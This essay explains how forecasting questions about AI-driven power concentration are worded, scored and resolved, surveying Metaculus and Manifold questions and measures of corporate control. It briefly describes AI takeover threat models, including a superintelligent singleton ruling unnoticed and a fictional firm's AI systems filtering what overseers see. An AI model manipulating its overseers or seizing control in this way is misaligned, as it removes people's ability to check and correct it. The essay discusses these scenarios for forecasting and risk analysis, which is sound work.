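# Defining control of the world in forecasting questions about AI and power concentration

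## What a question about control of the world has to specify

Forecasting questions about AI and power concentration concern the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will let one person, company, government or AI system gain control over a large part of the world. Forecasters answer with a probability or a date, which somebody later judges. The worry is that rulers and executives have always needed many other people to fight, administer and work for them, and AI systems that did this work would remove that need. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the feared outcome as a handful of people with the power to make all the important decisions about the future. Nobody publishes a figure for control of the world, so anyone who writes a question about it has to choose something else to measure. Depending on the measure, the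 answer can range from "almost certainly not" to "it has happened already".

### How forecasting questions work

A forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether it counts as Yes, No or void. The resolver is whoever or whatever applies those rules (a person, a panel, a data series, a program). The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post probabilities on such questions, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as its example of a bad question. The suggested replacement is about the score the United States will receive in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, a yearly rating of political rights and civil liberties that anyone can look up.

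This step is called operationalization, which means replacing a vague idea with something that people can observe and judge true or false. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. It is not a very good proxy for collapse, because a country could break up in 2049 after a respectable last score, or fall to the bottom of the ratings with every ministry still running.

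Some forecasting questions define their outcome using several tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a Metaculus question on the date of the first "general AI system". To count, a system must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with people who are trying to expose it as a machine.

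A forecasting platform combines many people's forecasts into one number. Metaculus takes the median of each person's latest probability, giving more weight to recent ones. With three equally weighted forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, while the mean would be 53%. Manifold runs a play-money market and uses the price as the probability, which its *FAQ* explains with an example. A Yes share pays 1 if the question resolves Yes. If the price is 0.50, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.10 per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up.

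Expert panels work more like surveys. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, sends out five or six questions a month, usually reports the median answer and pays prizes for accuracy. The questions come with detailed resolution criteria, which Murphy and colleagues say leave forecasters less room to read a question in different ways and make scoring possible.

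### Why forecasters predict the verdict

Scoring happens after the resolver has ruled, and it depends only on the ruling. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the result, where Yes is 1 and No is 0. Lower is better. Someone who answered 10% takes a penalty of 0.01 if the ruling is No and 0.81 if it is Yes. Now let *q* be the chance, in the forecaster's own opinion, of a Yes ruling. The penalty she should expect is

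*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Her best policy is to report her honest probability of a Yes ruling. Metaculus uses other formulas with the same property, and a Manifold trader's payout hangs on the ruling too.

Control of the world affects this calculation only through *q*, and sometimes only indirectly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that one actor will come to dominate the world by 2050, and thinks the criteria would catch half of such cases. If no actor comes to dominate the world, she thinks there is a 3% chance that some lesser event will satisfy the criteria. Then *q* = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.03, or about 4.9%, which is close to her 4% only by coincidence. If the question did resolve Yes, there would be about a six in ten chance that no actor had come to dominate the world.

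Forecasting questions need written resolution criteria mostly because people would disagree about the idea behind the question. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will be less informative. Its administrators therefore follow the written text when they can and otherwise void the question. They voided one on whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by January 2023, because the criteria did not fit the partial mobilization that Russia ordered. Manifold lets the market's creator decide, using personal judgment if they wish, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. If the same question were posted on both sites, forecasters would therefore be predicting how the written criteria apply on Metaculus and how the creator would rule on Manifold.

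Within days of a forecast, an event can occur that fits the idea behind the question but does not count under its wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. On June 12 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a government restricting an AI model, but it did not count because the question covered only initial public releases and Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had predicted the directive exactly would have received no credit for it.

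### What power is

Most definitions of power in this field go back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this to an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. An actor here can be a person, a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system.

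They then define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three components, and a scenario needs all of them:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power. One route is better access to models, whether through a lead that grows slowly, a sudden burst of AI systems improving AI systems, or theft and seizure. Control of chips and data centres is another. A government could also get more out of the same AI than its citizens do, because it already has a security apparatus to combine it with.
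- The actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force, or through control over what they know and believe.
- The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A leader whose AI systems carry out orders directly no longer depends on generals and officials who might refuse, and workers whom nobody needs cannot strike.

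A company that grew immensely rich but left everyone's political standing intact would fail on the second component. A junta that overran half the world but fell a year later would fail on the third, and a conqueror who managed it all without AI would fail on the first. Resolution criteria are awkward to draft because only the first component closely resembles anything statisticians count. The third is partly a claim about the future, so in practice it becomes a question of how long control must last.

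80,000 Hours uses the phrase "all of the important decisions". By that standard, even a successful coup against the most powerful government on Earth might not qualify, since no single institution makes all the important decisions today. The Stead and Hobbs definition depends instead on how many people lose their say, so a group that permanently disempowered five billion people and left the rest alone would qualify. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the future could therefore give different probabilities of "extreme power concentration" if they use different definitions.

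The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into four: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a rich person funds a political party, but someone with a lot of one often has little of another. A senior security official, for example, may command thousands of agents and live on a modest salary.

These kinds of power also differ in how well anyone has measured them. Economic power has the most extensive statistics, in national accounts, company reports and estimates of private wealth. 80,000 Hours uses these for its baseline, which is that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, though on some measures the United States is slightly over a quarter. For military power there are published budgets and counts of troops and weapons, though much is kept secret. Political power has ratings,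 such as Freedom in the World and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The Forecasting Research Institute used the latter to ask how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian; at present there are two, China and Russia. But these ratings describe how a state governs inside its borders, not how far its orders are followed abroad. Ideological power has no comparable series, only loose substitutes such as audience figures.

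### Singletons and decisive leads

Discussions of world control often use the term "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

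A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would all be singletons. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided it coordinates behaviour well enough. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

A singleton and extreme power concentration can each occur without the other. The democratic world republic is a singleton in which most people still have a say. If two AI-run autocracies split the planet and neither could remove the other, most of humanity would be powerless even though no single agency was at the top. It seems natural to read "one actor controls the world" as describing a singleton, and a forecaster who reads it that way should include some fairly benign futures that a forecaster worried about tyranny would leave out.

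A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. Stead and Hobbs use the term in a military sense, for a lead in AI-enabled weapons and intelligence that neutralises an adversary's deterrent and defences. Bostrom describes how such a lead could end in a singleton if the leader uses its technological superiority to stop everyone else from catching up. A state might hold the advantage for years without using it, and from outside those years could look like ordinary politics. Question writers therefore need to decide whether an unused advantage counts as control. People concerned about danger would probably count it, but it would be hard to resolve a question that way because there may be no event to point to.

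### Resources and outcomes

Every question about control of the world has the same basic difficulty. Power is the ability to get outcomes despite resistance, but statisticians record resources, such as money, chips, soldiers and territory. Resources help an actor get its way, but how much they help depends on who resists and with what.

Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. If "half of the world" meant half of that output, the answer would already have been Yes when the question was asked, yet hardly anyone thinks TSMC controls the world. A measure can also miss power that an actor does have. Through the June 2026 directive, the US government changed who could use two of the most advanced AI models without having built either, and a count of models developed would not have reflected that power.

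In a fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours article, an AI company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that oversees all American AI development. Its systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. By 2035, its executives and those of a second company get their way on every major decision through thousands of small nudges. They could seize the council openly but don't need to. A resolver who only counted seats would miss this influence, because Apex holds a minority of them.

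In the same story, the US economy triples while other nations stagnate. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output, tripling raises its share to exactly half (75 parts out of 150). A question that used share of output as a proxy for control would then correctly resolve Yes, but it would identify the United States as the controlling actor when a few executives are actually in control. Their own incomes might be too small to notice in the national accounts.

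Resource statistics are still useful. They are often the only thing a resolver can check, and they probably track power better the more extreme they get. An actor with 99% of the world's wealth would almost certainly get its way, whatever institutions formally survived, but a share of around one half is much weaker evidence of power.

### A draft question

A first draft of a forecasting question on this subject might read: "Will a single actor control at least half of the world before 2050?" The deadline is clear, since under the Metaculus conventions "before 2050" means before midnight UTC at the start of January 1, 2050. Five other things still need to be specified.

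1. The actor. A "single actor" could be a president, the state that the president leads, an alliance, a company or an AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate risks, and a forecaster who counts both should give a higher number than one who counts only people.
2. The quantity. Half of the world's output, wealth, computing hardware, weapons, land and population are six different questions, and the same actor need not lead on any two of them.
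3. The threshold. "At least half" has no fixed difficulty until the quantity is settled. For world output it is about twice the share of the largest economy today, and for advanced chip manufacturing one company is already far past it.
4. The duration. As written, one day above the line in 2041 would do. A reader with entrenchment in mind would want years, and would give a lower probability.
5. The resolver. Someone has to rule on the question in 2050, perhaps from statistics that the winner publishes. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton might choose to run things in a way that its inhabitants would barely detect in daily life, in which case an honest resolver, working carefully from the public record, would answer No.

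## Questions asked so far and the forecasts they received

People have been posting questions like the draft question for several years, mostly on Metaculus and Manifold. Some are about a single power above all others, some are about companies or states, and a few are about whether AI will concentrate power or wealth in general. The forecasts range from 3% to 69%, and much of that spread probably comes from the wording. The comments below on the Metaculus questions are based on their titles. The full resolution criteria may rule out some of the readings discussed, but people who quote a forecast usually give only the title and percentage.

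### One power above all others

The closest match to the draft question is Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton as opposed to a multipolar world* (2023). Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In October 2024 the combined forecast was 50%, and about half of the individual answers lay between 17% and 74%. By November 2025 the combined forecast had dropped to 33%.

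Forecasters have to decide what the answer should be if transformative AI never arrives. Metaculus plans to resolve the question on January 1, 2050. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance of transformative AI by then, and a 50% chance that it would lead to a singleton, would answer 50% if she assumes that the technology arrives and 35% if she doesn't. This 15-point difference is nearly as large as the forecast's fall between 2024 and 2025.

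The word "singleton" is also open to dispute. Suppose that in 2045 the United States and China let a joint inspectorate, run mostly by AI systems, shut down any data centre on Earth, while both countries keep their own armies and taxes. One reader would call the inspectorate a singleton because nobody can build anything that threatens it. Another would look for control over taxation and territory, as in Bostrom's definition, and conclude that the world is still multipolar.

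The price is much higher, at 64%, on a Manifold question about whether a lone superintelligence will turn into a singleton, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. Superintelligence here means AI vastly more intelligent than people across many domains. Under the full wording, the superintelligence only has to become "more powerful than any single government" and doesn't have to rule anything. The question comes from a list of predictions by the researcher Jacy Anthis, who explained in the comments that the answer depends on the order of events. The answer is Yes if the first superintelligence overtakes every government before anyone creates another, even if the "sufficiently long period" is only two weeks.

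Superintelligences may also be hard to count. A laboratory might run a million copies of one model and let customers retrain them until the copies had little in common. Some readers would still count one superintelligence, and others would count many. The market's creator will decide, taking Anthis's clarifications into account. Trading closes in 2300.

Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* received a forecast of 6% in December 2024 and 7% in September 2025, when Metaculus counted 147 forecasters. Readers would disagree about whether an AI system that set the law for nearly everyone on Earth counts as a "government". If it does, 7% by 2100 is hard to reconcile with a 33% chance of a singleton by 2050. The two forecasts may come from largely different people, though, and the 33% may be conditional on transformative AI.

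### Companies

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, includes two about corporate power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction, which excludes any AI takeover that kills everyone.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy* (2024) had a forecast of 7% in February 2025, 3% that July and 6% in November. The question's weak point is the word "dominate", which could mean either having power over most businesses or accounting for most of the economy. A company might supply the AI that four-fifths of the world's businesses run on, and be able to ruin any of them by cutting it off, while its own revenue came to a twentieth of world output.

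These low figures don't seem to reflect a belief that governments will build AGI. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. They apparently expect a company to build AGI first and still not dominate, though the forecasts were made almost a year apart and may come from different people.

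The company questions' scheduled resolution date of January 1, 2036 may also be too early. The site's October 2026 forecast for the first general AI system was November 8, 2030, which puts the fifth anniversary in November 2035. If AGI came even two months later than forecast, the anniversary would fall after the scheduled date. That date may only be a placeholder, but it's unclear from the title whether the resolver should wait for the anniversary.

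*Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question about military strength. The Metaculus forecast was 10% in early 2025 and had fallen to 6% by November. A company might have military power even if it were formally only a government supplier. For example, it might operate a fleet of armed drones under contract, with software keys that only its own engineers hold, and would then control the drones in a dispute with the government.

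will_aldred (2024) also wrote a question on whether nuclear deterrence will no longer hold five years after AGI, which stood at 30% in October 2025. That is the highest figure here for anything military, but no particular actor has to benefit. Readers could disagree about a state that announces it can track every enemy submarine when its rivals only half believe it.

A government can also take control of an AI company. In November 2025, 80 Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. The government's June 2026 directive on access to Anthropic's models would be a good test of what counts as control. Some readers might accept it as control because it took an important decision away from the company, but others would want the government to appoint the managers.

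Company size is much easier to check. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly traded company have a market cap* gave June 2028 as their median date for the first company worth $5 trillion. The chip designer Nvidia was already worth more than $5.2 trillion in May 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *These 5 Companies Will Be Worth More Than $10 Trillion By 2030* (2026). For the first $10 trillion company, the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first publicly traded company achieve a $10 trillion market* (2018) was June 2031 when forecasting closed in June 2025. That month, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will Nvidia's market capitalization surpass $10 trillion?* (2025) was May 2040, so forecasters may have expected another company to reach $10 trillion first.

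If a question depends on a company's market value, people are unlikely to dispute much more than whether a share price counts when it crosses the threshold at noon but falls back before the close. But market value, like TSMC's share of chipmaking, is weak evidence of control.

### States

Questions about national output tend to compare countries. *What will be the China-to-USA GDP ratio in 2050?*, a question by the Metaculus user emilowk, received a median answer of 1.17, meaning a Chinese economy 17% larger than the American one. The ratio would be about the same whether China and the United States had 20% and 17% of world output or 54% and 46%, which would leave nothing for other countries. Two readers could also disagree over the ratio itself if China were ahead after adjusting for its lower prices but behind at market exchange rates.

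A Manifold user called Jan opened a market on how world output will be distributed among countries in 2050. Accrue's listing *Markets by Jan* shows 16 traders for it. If the European Union became a federal state in 2048, the traders might disagree about how many countries to count. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats one dominant economy as a serious possibility, and suggests that its most likely form is a coalition of the United States and its allies that uses export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In that case, forecasters would have to decide whether the coalition counts as a country.

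Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?*, whose text comes from Metaculus, has far more detailed criteria. It resolves yes if two of six tests are met before 2100. One test is that the Constitution is out of force for more than 365 days, and another is that the same happens to Congress or the Supreme Court. A third is met if presidential term limits are suspended for any length of time, and a fourth if a president gains the ability, also for any length of time, to pass laws without the consent of Congress. The price on Manifold was 26% in November 2025.

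Even these tests leave some room for argument. In a long war, the states might ratify an amendment that ends term limits, and Congress might pass a statute that lets the president legislate by decree. One resolver would count two tests as met and answer Yes, while another would count only one and answer No, because Congress consented to the decrees by passing the statute. But they would be disagreeing about a particular clause, which a later version of the question could fix.

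### Power, wealth and dystopia

Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth* is copied from a set of forecasting questions about AI that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published in 2024. An increase in the concentration of either is enough for a Yes. The resolver will consider the gap between median and top-percentile pay, the distribution of power, media coverage and other factors. The change has to be "wow, this is very different and very bad", so slightly richer billionaires and slightly more surveillance would not qualify. The text opens with "I'll decide", where "I" was originally Carlini and is now presumably whoever copied the question.

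Under these criteria, the answer is Yes if everyone is richer but a few people have all the power. The answer is less clear if top pay rose fiftyfold in three years, median pay doubled and politics carried on as before. One reader would answer Yes because wealth would be far more concentrated, while another would answer No because hardly anyone would be worse off and so nothing "very bad" would have happened.

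Manifold's *Will AGI lead to a utopia* lists utopia and power concentration as competing answers, at 60% and 31%, with 9% on "other". It has no resolution criteria, and traders complained about this in the comments. Several pointed out that both could happen at once, and one wondered how present-day Singapore would be classified. If four families owned every AI system and paid everyone else a generous income, the resolver would have to choose between utopia, power concentration and "other". The 31% is therefore not the probability of power concentration, since some traders may have counted concentrated but comfortable futures as utopia.

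Both sites also have a question based on five possible AI futures described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One is "AI-Dystopia", in which AI does great harm but civilisation recognisably continues. Its probability was 22.9% in February 2025 on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) and 9% in May 2025 on Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*. Metaculus plans to resolve its question in 2050, while the Manifold market runs to 2150. The Manifold creator says the market is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use the market's prices as a guide when resolving it, so traders are partly forecasting each other's trades.

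One trader asked whether power concentrated in the hands of the wealthy would count as AI-Dystopia. Readers could easily disagree about that if nobody was going hungry. Another trader joked that a real dystopia would force the market to resolve as "Singularia", the future in which AIs act as benevolent gods.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also combines separate claims in one of its 24 risks, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Experts who rated this risk gave an average 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. Across the whole panel,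 23.5% chose it as one of their three main concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher.

The definition describes a concentration of power and resources "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". It is unclear how an expert should answer if they expect a handful of people to run the world but share the proceeds fairly. The list also has a separate item for inequality and unemployment, so people worried mainly about money could express that concern under either item.

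"Catastrophic" is just as broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is less than 2% of Nvidia's market value in May 2026. If an AI monopoly overcharged its customers by $150 billion without bringing down any government, one expert could call that a catastrophe and another a competition case. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different routes to them. The published average of 18% mixes these together, so readers can't tell how much of it reflects fear of tyranny.

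### The forecasts side by side

| Question | Proxy | Date or duration | Resolver | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: transformative AI results in a singleton | None in title | No duration in title | Metaculus administrators | 50% (Oct 2024, 54 people); 33% (Nov 2025, 59) |
| Manifold: one superintelligence long enough to become a singleton | More power than any single government | Until a second superintelligence exists | Market creator, with Anthis's clarifications | 64% (18 traders) |
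| Metaculus: one government over most of the world | 80% of population and economy | By 2100 | Metaculus administrators | 6% (Dec 2024, 145); 7% (Sept 2025, 147) |
| Metaculus: one AI company dominates the world economy | None in title | Five years after AGI | Metaculus administrators | 7% (Feb 2025, 54); 3% (July 2025, 58); 6% (Nov 2025, 70) |
| Metaculus: an AI company is a military power | None in title | Five years after AGI | Metaculus administrators | 10% (Feb 2025, 55); 6% (Nov 2025, 59) |
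| Metaculus: first $10 trillion company | Stock market value | No duration in title | Metaculus administrators | June 2031 (June 2025, 82) |
| emilowk: China-to-US ratio | GDP | In 2050 | Metaculus administrators | 1.17 (Oct 2024, 133) |
| Manifold: US dictatorship | Two of six tests | Before 2100; over 365 days for some tests | Market creator | 26% (Nov 2025, 14) |
| Manifold: Carlini's question | Pay gaps, distribution of power, media coverage | By 2027 or by 2030 | Market creator | 50% and 69% (1 trader) |
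| Manifold: utopia or concentration | None | None stated | Market creator | 31% concentration (48) |
| Metaculus: AI-Dystopia | None in title | Resolves 2050 | Metaculus administrators | 22.9% (Feb 2025, 220) |
| Manifold: AI-Dystopia | "Great harm" | Closes 2150 | Market creator, guided by the price | 9% (May 2025, 69) |
| Saeri and colleagues: power centralization and unfair distribution | Deaths, losses or civilisation-scale harm | 2025 to 2030 | Nobody | 18% (late 2025, part of a panel of 272) |

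On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system. The site's questions on what AI companies will do with their power have each drawn between 54 and 70 forecasters, and other questions in the same series have drawn fewer. In October 2026, 29 people had forecast American income inequality, and 41 had put a 1% chance on the activation of an AI windfall clause, a company's promise to share out extraordinary profits.

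With so few people, a handful of newcomers can move the result. In the singleton question's 2024 forecast, about 14 of the 54 people gave answers between the lower quartile (17%) and the median (50%). If those answers were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones were about 2.4 percentage points apart. Five newcomers with low answers would then lower an unweighted median by two and a half places, or about 6 points, even if nobody else changed their forecast. The actual effect could be larger because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. Both percentages for Carlini's question come from a market with a single trader, so there are no separate forecasts to combine.

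## Deciding who the actor is and when ownership counts as control

The answer to the draft question can depend on which kinds of actor count. Suppose that in 2045 an AI company operates 55% of the world's AI chips, and its founder holds 40% of its shares. Its home government has legal authority over it and over a second company that operates another 20% of the chips. If only people count as actors, and control is proportional to ownership, the founder controls 22% of the chips (40% of 55%) and the answer is No. If companies count, the first company controls 55% and the answer is Yes. If states count and legal authority is enough for control, the government controls 75% and the answer is also Yes.

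### How grouping changes the answer

Counting every kind of actor can't lower the probability, but how much it raises it depends on how often different kinds of actor would have control together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a state will control half of the world, 4% that a company will, 3% that an AI system will and 1% that a person will. If the last three could only happen along with the first (for example, if a dictator owned the company whose AI ran the state), the chance that some actor will control half is 10%. If no two of the four could happen together, it is 18%.

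Coalitions need the strictest definition, because a large enough group always qualifies. The member states of the United Nations jointly govern nearly everyone on Earth, so if they count as a coalition, the answer is already Yes. Requiring a treaty wouldn't help much, since they are all parties to the UN Charter.

It is hard to decide whether a state's legal authority over a company counts as control. If it does, every government controls all the companies on its territory, and a question about companies becomes a question about where they are headquartered. Counting only ownership would mean that the US government had no control over Anthropic's models in June 2026, when it decided who could use them. As a compromise, question writers could say that a government controls a company's resources when it decides what the company does with them, but not when it only forbids a few uses.

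### Shares and voting power

The founder's 40% of the shares may give her much more or much less than 40% of the control. One way to measure her control is the Shapley–Shubik index, which *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard game-theoretic measure of voting power. Suppose the voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The voter whose arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal, so all the voters' indices add up to 1.

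Suppose the founder has 40 votes, sixty other shareholders have one vote each, and 51 votes are needed to win. The founder is equally likely to arrive in any of the 61 positions.

- In positions 1 to 11, at most ten others have arrived before her. Her 40 votes bring the total to 50 at most, which is too few.
- In positions 12 to 51, the others have between 11 and 50 votes. They are losing without her and win when she joins.
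- In positions 52 to 61, the others already have at least 51 votes and don't need her.

She is pivotal in 40 of the 61 positions, which gives her about 66% of the voting power. The other 60 share the remaining 34%, or about 0.6% each. With 51 votes she would have all of the power, because she could win alone and nobody could win without her.

The same calculation works for other stakes, as long as there are 100 votes in total and everyone else has one:

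| Largest holder's votes | Share of voting power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 25 | 33% |
| 34 | 51% |
| 40 | 66% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 51 | 100% |

If "half" meant half of the voting power, about a third of the shares would be enough, provided the other shareholders were small. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, give the example of a company whose three owners hold 40%, 30% and 30%. Any two of them can outvote the third, so each has a third of the power. A 40% stake has no voting power if a single owner holds the other 60%.

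The index also assumes that every order is equally likely, so it ignores alliances and rivalries between shareholders. If the sixty small shareholders were employees who always voted with the founder, she would win every vote. She would have no power if they signed an agreement to vote together, because they would have 60 votes. Low turnout can also give her control. Where a company decides by a majority of the votes cast, she wins alone, by 40 votes to 39, once 21 of the sixty don't vote. For a resolver, the records of recent shareholder meetings are probably better evidence of control than the index.

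### The 147 companies

The best-known attempt to measure control on a world scale is *The network of global corporate control* by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011). They used 2007 data from Orbis, a commercial database of companies and shareholders, and picked out 43,060 transnational companies, meaning roughly those with at least a 10% stake in companies in more than one country. They then followed ownership links up to shareholders and down to subsidiaries, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders with a million links.

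The database records ownership, so they needed a rule for turning it into control. They tried three. Under the linear rule, control is proportional to shares. Under the threshold rule, which they used for their main results, a shareholder with more than 50% has all the control and the others have none. The relative rule squares each holder's share and divides it by the sum of everyone's squares, so a holder who is much bigger than the rest gets nearly everything. Here is how much control a 40% stake carries under each rule, with the Shapley–Shubik index for comparison:

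| Other shareholders | Linear | Threshold | Relative | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty with 1% each | 40% | 0% | 96% | 66% |
| Two with 30% each | 40% | 0% | 47% | 33% |
| One with 60% | 40% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

The next step was to follow control along chains of companies. The network control of shareholder *i* is

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ(*v*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ),

where *C*ᵢⱼ is *i*'s control over company *j*, *v*ⱼ is *j*'s revenue and *c*ⱼ is *j*'s own network control. A shareholder therefore gets credit for the revenue of the companies it controls and of everything they control in turn. Vitali and colleagues added a correction for companies that own one another in a circle, since the formula would otherwise count the same control many times.

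A person can control far more than she owns through a chain of companies. If she owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, her economic stake in the third is about 13%, but under the threshold rule she controls all of it.

They found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, held 80% of the control over the revenue of all the transnational companies. A tightly connected core of 147 companies held nearly 40%. These companies owned most of one another's shares, so they had almost full control over themselves. About three quarters of them were financial firms. Control was highly concentrated under all three rules, so the threshold rule alone probably did not produce the result.

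The 40% figure is a share of control over the revenue of transnational companies, so it excludes armies, governments and purely domestic businesses. It also excludes the power a company has through its own operations. Walmart was near the top by revenue, but its network control was zero because it held no shares in other transnational companies.

German-language newspapers nevertheless reported that 147 financial groups rule the world. Faust (2014), in *"Global Corporate Control"?*, objects that much of the core's apparent power comes from other people's money. Many banks own fund managers, which hold shares on behalf of savers, insurers and pension funds. The study seems to have credited those shares to the banks, although a bank earns only fees on them and the clients would keep the shares if the bank went bankrupt. Barclays, ranked first in the study, owned the largest of these fund managers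 at the time. Faust also asks whether State Street's holdings were counted twice, because it looks after shares for other funds. In his own research, he found no sign that banks impose a common policy on all their funds.

These are good reasons to doubt that the banks were in charge, but weaker reasons to doubt that control was concentrated, because somebody, often the fund manager, still votes on the clients' behalf.

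To count as a single actor, the 147 companies would also have to act together. Vitali and colleagues wrote that no study had established whether they ever had. A simple model in *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships* (2013) reproduces many features of the network, including a core with a similar share of control, without companies deliberately seeking power, so the core's existence is not evidence of a common plan.

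Mizuno and colleagues criticise the threshold rule for different reasons. Suppose company C owns 30% of company A and most of company D, which owns another 25% of A. C can then direct 55% of A's votes, but under the rule C has no control over A because neither block alone is a majority. If D owned most of A, the rule would credit all of A's revenue to both C and D.

Their alternative applies the Shapley–Shubik index along whole chains of ownership and gives control only to the owners at the top. They calculated it from 2016 Orbis data on 49 million companies. The fund manager BlackRock ranked first by direct holdings but 31,340th when control passed up to its own shareholders. The Chinese government holds most of its shares through agencies and state companies, so it ranked 272nd by direct holdings but first when those indirect holdings were included.

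The new measure is odd too. It always assigns a company to one of its shareholders, even when the largest holds only 21%, as at BlackRock, so it never counts a company's managers as independent. Vanguard, another fund manager, falls from second to 360,167th, while the index funds it runs come sixth. Depending on the measure, the same database could therefore show either an American fund manager or the Chinese government as the shareholder that controls the most.

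### Rules for counting

The choice between these measures should depend on the question's purpose. For a question about who could end up in charge, each resource has to count toward only one actor's share, because otherwise the shares could add up to several times the total. Three rules cover most cases.

1. An alliance counts as one actor if it has a common body that can give its members binding orders about the resource, and they have obeyed such an order when at least one of them objected. Otherwise each member counts separately. Governments that coordinate their export controls would not qualify if any of them could drop out the next morning.
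2. All of a subsidiary's resources count for whoever casts a majority of the votes at its shareholder meetings, including votes cast through other companies it controls. The same test then applies to that owner, and so on upwards until nobody has a majority. Companies in the middle of the chain get nothing. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017), in *Global ownership and corporate control networks*, found that control through intermediate companies matters for 54% of foreign subsidiaries and 15% of domestic ones, so a rule that stopped at the first owner would often name the wrong actor.
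3. If someone holds shares or other property for somebody else, it counts for whichever of them decides how to use it. A fund manager that votes its clients' shares as it likes gets the votes, though not the wealth. A cousin who holds a president's shares and votes as instructed gets neither.

Studies of corporate control have used cutoffs from 5% to 50%, according to Mizuno and colleagues. A majority is the safest cutoff for a forecasting question because only one actor can hold it. With a 20% cutoff, five shareholders could each count as controlling the same company. But a majority cutoff understates the power of large minority holders. In 2015, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were together the largest owner of 88% of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, but they would count as controlling almost none of them under a majority rule because their stakes rarely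 exceeded 10%.

### AI systems as actors

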